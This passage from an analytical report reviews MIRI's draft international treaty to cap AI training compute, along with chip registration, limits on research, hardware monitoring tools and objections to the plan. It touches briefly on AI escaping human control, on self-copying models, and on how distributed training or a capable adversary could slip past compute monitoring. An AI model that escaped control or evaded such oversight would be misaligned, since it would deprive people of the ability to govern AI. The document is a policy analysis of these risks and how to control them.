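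His comparison leaves out that defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months before GLM-5.3 arrived. We therefore can't infer from a quiet September what would have happened in April, when nobody had repaired those flaws. The quiet is equally consistent with the restriction having worked. The October disclosures don't settle the matter either, because a defender may have found the disclosed flaws first. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but doesn't name the models involved.

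Months of early access to a better model help defenders most when they have something to repair, because once a flaw is fixed in every copy of a program, no attacker can exploit it, whichever model they use. Early access does little to stop fraud with a cloned voice, which relies on a person's trust in a relative. Puri shares the doubt that Pilz and colleagues raised about biology, because a vaccine has to reach a whole population.

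## Proposals for an international cap on AI training

Laws that require developers to report on large models still let them train such models, and open-weight models have lately matched the leading models' abilities within months. Barnett and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to be able to stop the training itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which Barnett co-wrote, contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The treaty is meant to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

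The main worry behind the proposed ban is AI that escapes human control. On this view, one such system anywhere could be fatal, so the ban would have to hold in every country, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its technical body's decisions.

### The limits on training

| Training run | Size, FLOP | Rule | Reason for the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
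| New model | Above 10^24 | Banned | Slightly below the compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, which leaves a margin for better algorithms |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10^23 | Banned | Nobody can recall published models, but governments can prevent large changes to them |
| Either kind | From 10^22 up to the ban | Needs approval and monitoring | Shows officials what medium-sized models can do; too large for hobbyists to reach by accident |
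| Either kind | Below 10^22 | Free | Models of this size have so far appeared harmless |

The limit for new models is 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold. DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times that limit, and even the small Llama 3 8B would have needed approval. By the authors' count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. They cite the 1922 naval treaty, which made navies scrap ships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists.

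To get approval, a developer would give officials its training code, supervised access to its data and an estimate of the operations needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Officials could make exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They describe their numbers as guesses. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately, much faster than ordinary legislation could, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it.

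### Registering chips

So that inspectors know which chips to check, governments would have to register every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s within 120 days of the treaty's start. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and go on using them for permitted work, but would have to house them in facilities open to inspection. Officials would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

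The authors set the registration threshold at 16 H100s partly to match the training limits. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. An unregistered cluster could therefore train a small model, but training a banned one would be impractical. The threshold fits the limit on existing models less well, because the same chips would reach 10^23 operations in about 73 days.

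A lower chip threshold would leave less room for secret training but would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Few individuals own 16 H100s, so a threshold of 16 would hardly affect hobbyists. Scher and colleagues say governments might have to lower it to eight, which would mean searching for more and smaller sites.

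The main reason to lower the registration threshold is that training could be spread over many small sites. Newer methods reduce the data that chips have to exchange during training, so the chips can be further apart. If these methods improve enough, a developer could train a banned model on clusters that are each too small to require registration, much as buyers in the 1990s combined computers that weren't subject to controls.

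Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that start-ups have already trained modest models, with up to 10 billion parameters, across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Barnett cites a 2026 project that did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model.

The draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are. This makes the arrangement illegal but doesn't help detect it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. He accepts that a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks.

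### Restricting research

Better algorithms would also force governments to lower the 16-chip threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the threshold would have to drop to about five chips after one year and below one chip after two and a half. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it would have to drop below one chip in about 14 months. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

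The draft would restrict research on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on methods for training outside monitored facilities. It would also restrict research on better AI chips and ways of making them, partly because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is harder to find. Officials would allow some of this work under supervision and prohibit the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

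To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Governments would offer whistleblowers asylum. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Officials could track that many people, but about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences. The authors concede that a few people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers would be hard to detect.

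Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, used past discoveries to examine whether limits on compute could slow research without a separate ban. He listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each one, he added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments, where the paper gave enough detail, and recorded the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many improvements would have fitted under various caps.

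Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the algorithmic innovations studied. Limiting researchers to eight H100 chips would also have ruled out only about half. The original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations, 1/250 of the level at which the draft treaty requires approval. The machine it used had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

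Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no operations, because some improvements perform the same calculation more efficiently and can be tested without a full training run. Such improvements can still need a lot of hardware. For example, researchers developed ZeRO, a method for training large models across many chips, on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This seems right for caps near those levels, but the study has several gaps:

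- The papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale, so the true costs were higher.
- Researchers under a cap would probably use their compute more carefully, so they might have needed less than the papers report.
- The study counts every improvement equally. If the most valuable ones pay off only at large scale, as Josephson argued about DeepSeek's methods, losing half the list could mean losing more than half the progress.
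- It covers only pre-training and leaves out whatever closed companies discovered and kept secret.

The conclusion may also become outdated. The compute used for improvements that needed a significant amount of it grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the typical improvement of this kind will need about 10^24 operations by 2028, and a cap at that level might start to slow research.

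Barnett also infers that American chip controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic research in rival countries. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint from Alibaba's Justin Lin that serving customers left his team little compute for research. Chinese laboratories may have enough chips to invent new methods but too few to test them at full scale.

### How governments could lose the option

A training ban depends on advanced models needing large, monitored clusters, which training across many sites would undermine, and on models below the limit staying harmless. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that could make restraint much harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one:

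| Rating | Developments |
| --- | --- |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI, or large gains from longer inference; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can operate and copy itself without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training across many sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
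| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; lack of credible enforcement |

These ratings are Barnett's judgement, but they explain why he wants governments to act early. Three of the four reversible problems are political, while all five in the top row concern the technology. If a government waits for the politics to improve, a limit may no longer work. Barnett admits that nobody can say where the point of no return is.

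His term "catastrophically dangerous" covers models that could directly cause a disaster, models that could substantially help build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either.

Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use, which is much harder than controlling training. Because a finished model runs on only a few chips, officials would have to watch a far larger number of small clusters. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many machines.

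To enforce a training limit, inspectors need only establish that nobody is training a large model, without having to work out what people are using models for. Training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slower links could prevent a data centre from training new models while still letting it run existing ones.

The draft treaty therefore lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues allowed this because it wasn't clear to them in August 2025 that such models could do much to bring superintelligence closer. They may need to revisit that view as models improve. The permission also limits what the treaty could do about ordinary misuse. If the treaty took effect now, people could keep using GLM-5.3 for cyberattacks.

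### Whether the hardware checks would work

Ansari, a researcher at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and rated how close each is to practical use. Governments could already inspect data centres and monitor their electricity use. Chip registries and software that checks a chip's location need engineering work but no fundamental research. Counters built into chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off switches all need more research and development. Ansari concludes that the tools most needed for a treaty are the least developed.

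Current tools for detecting AI training are fairly crude. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but it can't by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published the rate of false alarms. Software that classifies computing jobs has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when users cooperated, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against users who try to disguise their work.

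Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, which would then take another four years to spread widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Even if the compute needed for a given ability fell only threefold a year, it would fall about 420-fold in five and a half years. Scher and colleagues, who use the same source, hope to add controls to existing chips within one or two years if governments are already tracking those chips.

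A treaty adopted soon would therefore have to rely at first on human inspectors in data centres, as the draft proposes. If they couldn't tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Ansari thinks the standard should be hardware that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspection, because perfect protection is unrealistic.

Ansari's assessment is only partly an independent check on MIRI's plan, because its favourable rating of inspections relies on earlier work by Barnett and colleagues. Ansari also warns that inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

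### The objections

Many governments would find the inspections too intrusive. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deeply distrusting each other. The draft is more lenient toward its leading members, because the council must approve each of these inspections unanimously. The United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory, and would have to rely on their intelligence services to watch each other.

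Monitoring chips and researchers could also help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because if a private company built a controllable superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people might control it. That is a good answer if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, the surveillance would start long before it prevented anything.

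The authors concede that restrictions on research are "controversial and normally a bad idea". They cite the American law of 1946 that made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. The courts never settled whether that law violates free speech. The authors hope the rules would do negligible damage outside AI, though they might have to be fairly broad within it. The boundary would be hard to draw, since a better way to train general models can also improve a medical model.

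The authors admit that their plan would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and give up the American lead. To reduce the loss, they would let people keep using existing models and would exempt safe applications. But companies couldn't replace their best models with better ones, and could update them only with training runs of up to 10^23 operations.

Getting governments to agree is an even bigger obstacle. The authors acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. They sketch a gradual route from joint declarations and exchanges of information, to advance notice of large training runs, and finally to limits. They argue that partial agreements would be weak because a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and a pact between the two countries might last a couple of years before someone else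 caught up.

To deal with holdouts, the draft allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities, even in countries that never joined. It cites the 2025 strikes on Iran's enrichment plants as a precedent, though it stresses that a precedent shows only that something can be done. The Iranian precedent is discouraging because inspectors have been unable to account for the country's enriched uranium since the bombing, and a trained model is much easier to copy and hide than uranium.

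Finally, many people doubt that the danger justifies any of this. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably decide that a treaty enforced by air strikes is the greater danger.

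Sceptics might prefer to build better defences or wait for clearer evidence. The paper argues that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper to carry out than to stop, and that the evidence may arrive only after someone has trained the dangerous model. The risk that evidence will arrive too late is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how strict a cap should be, since it could justify a limit at almost any level.

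Barnett asks governments that aren't convinced to at least keep the option of a halt open by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring tools, following AI capabilities and talking to rivals. These steps would cost far less than a halt, and most would also help enforce export controls. But none of them slows algorithmic progress, which he considers almost impossible to reverse.
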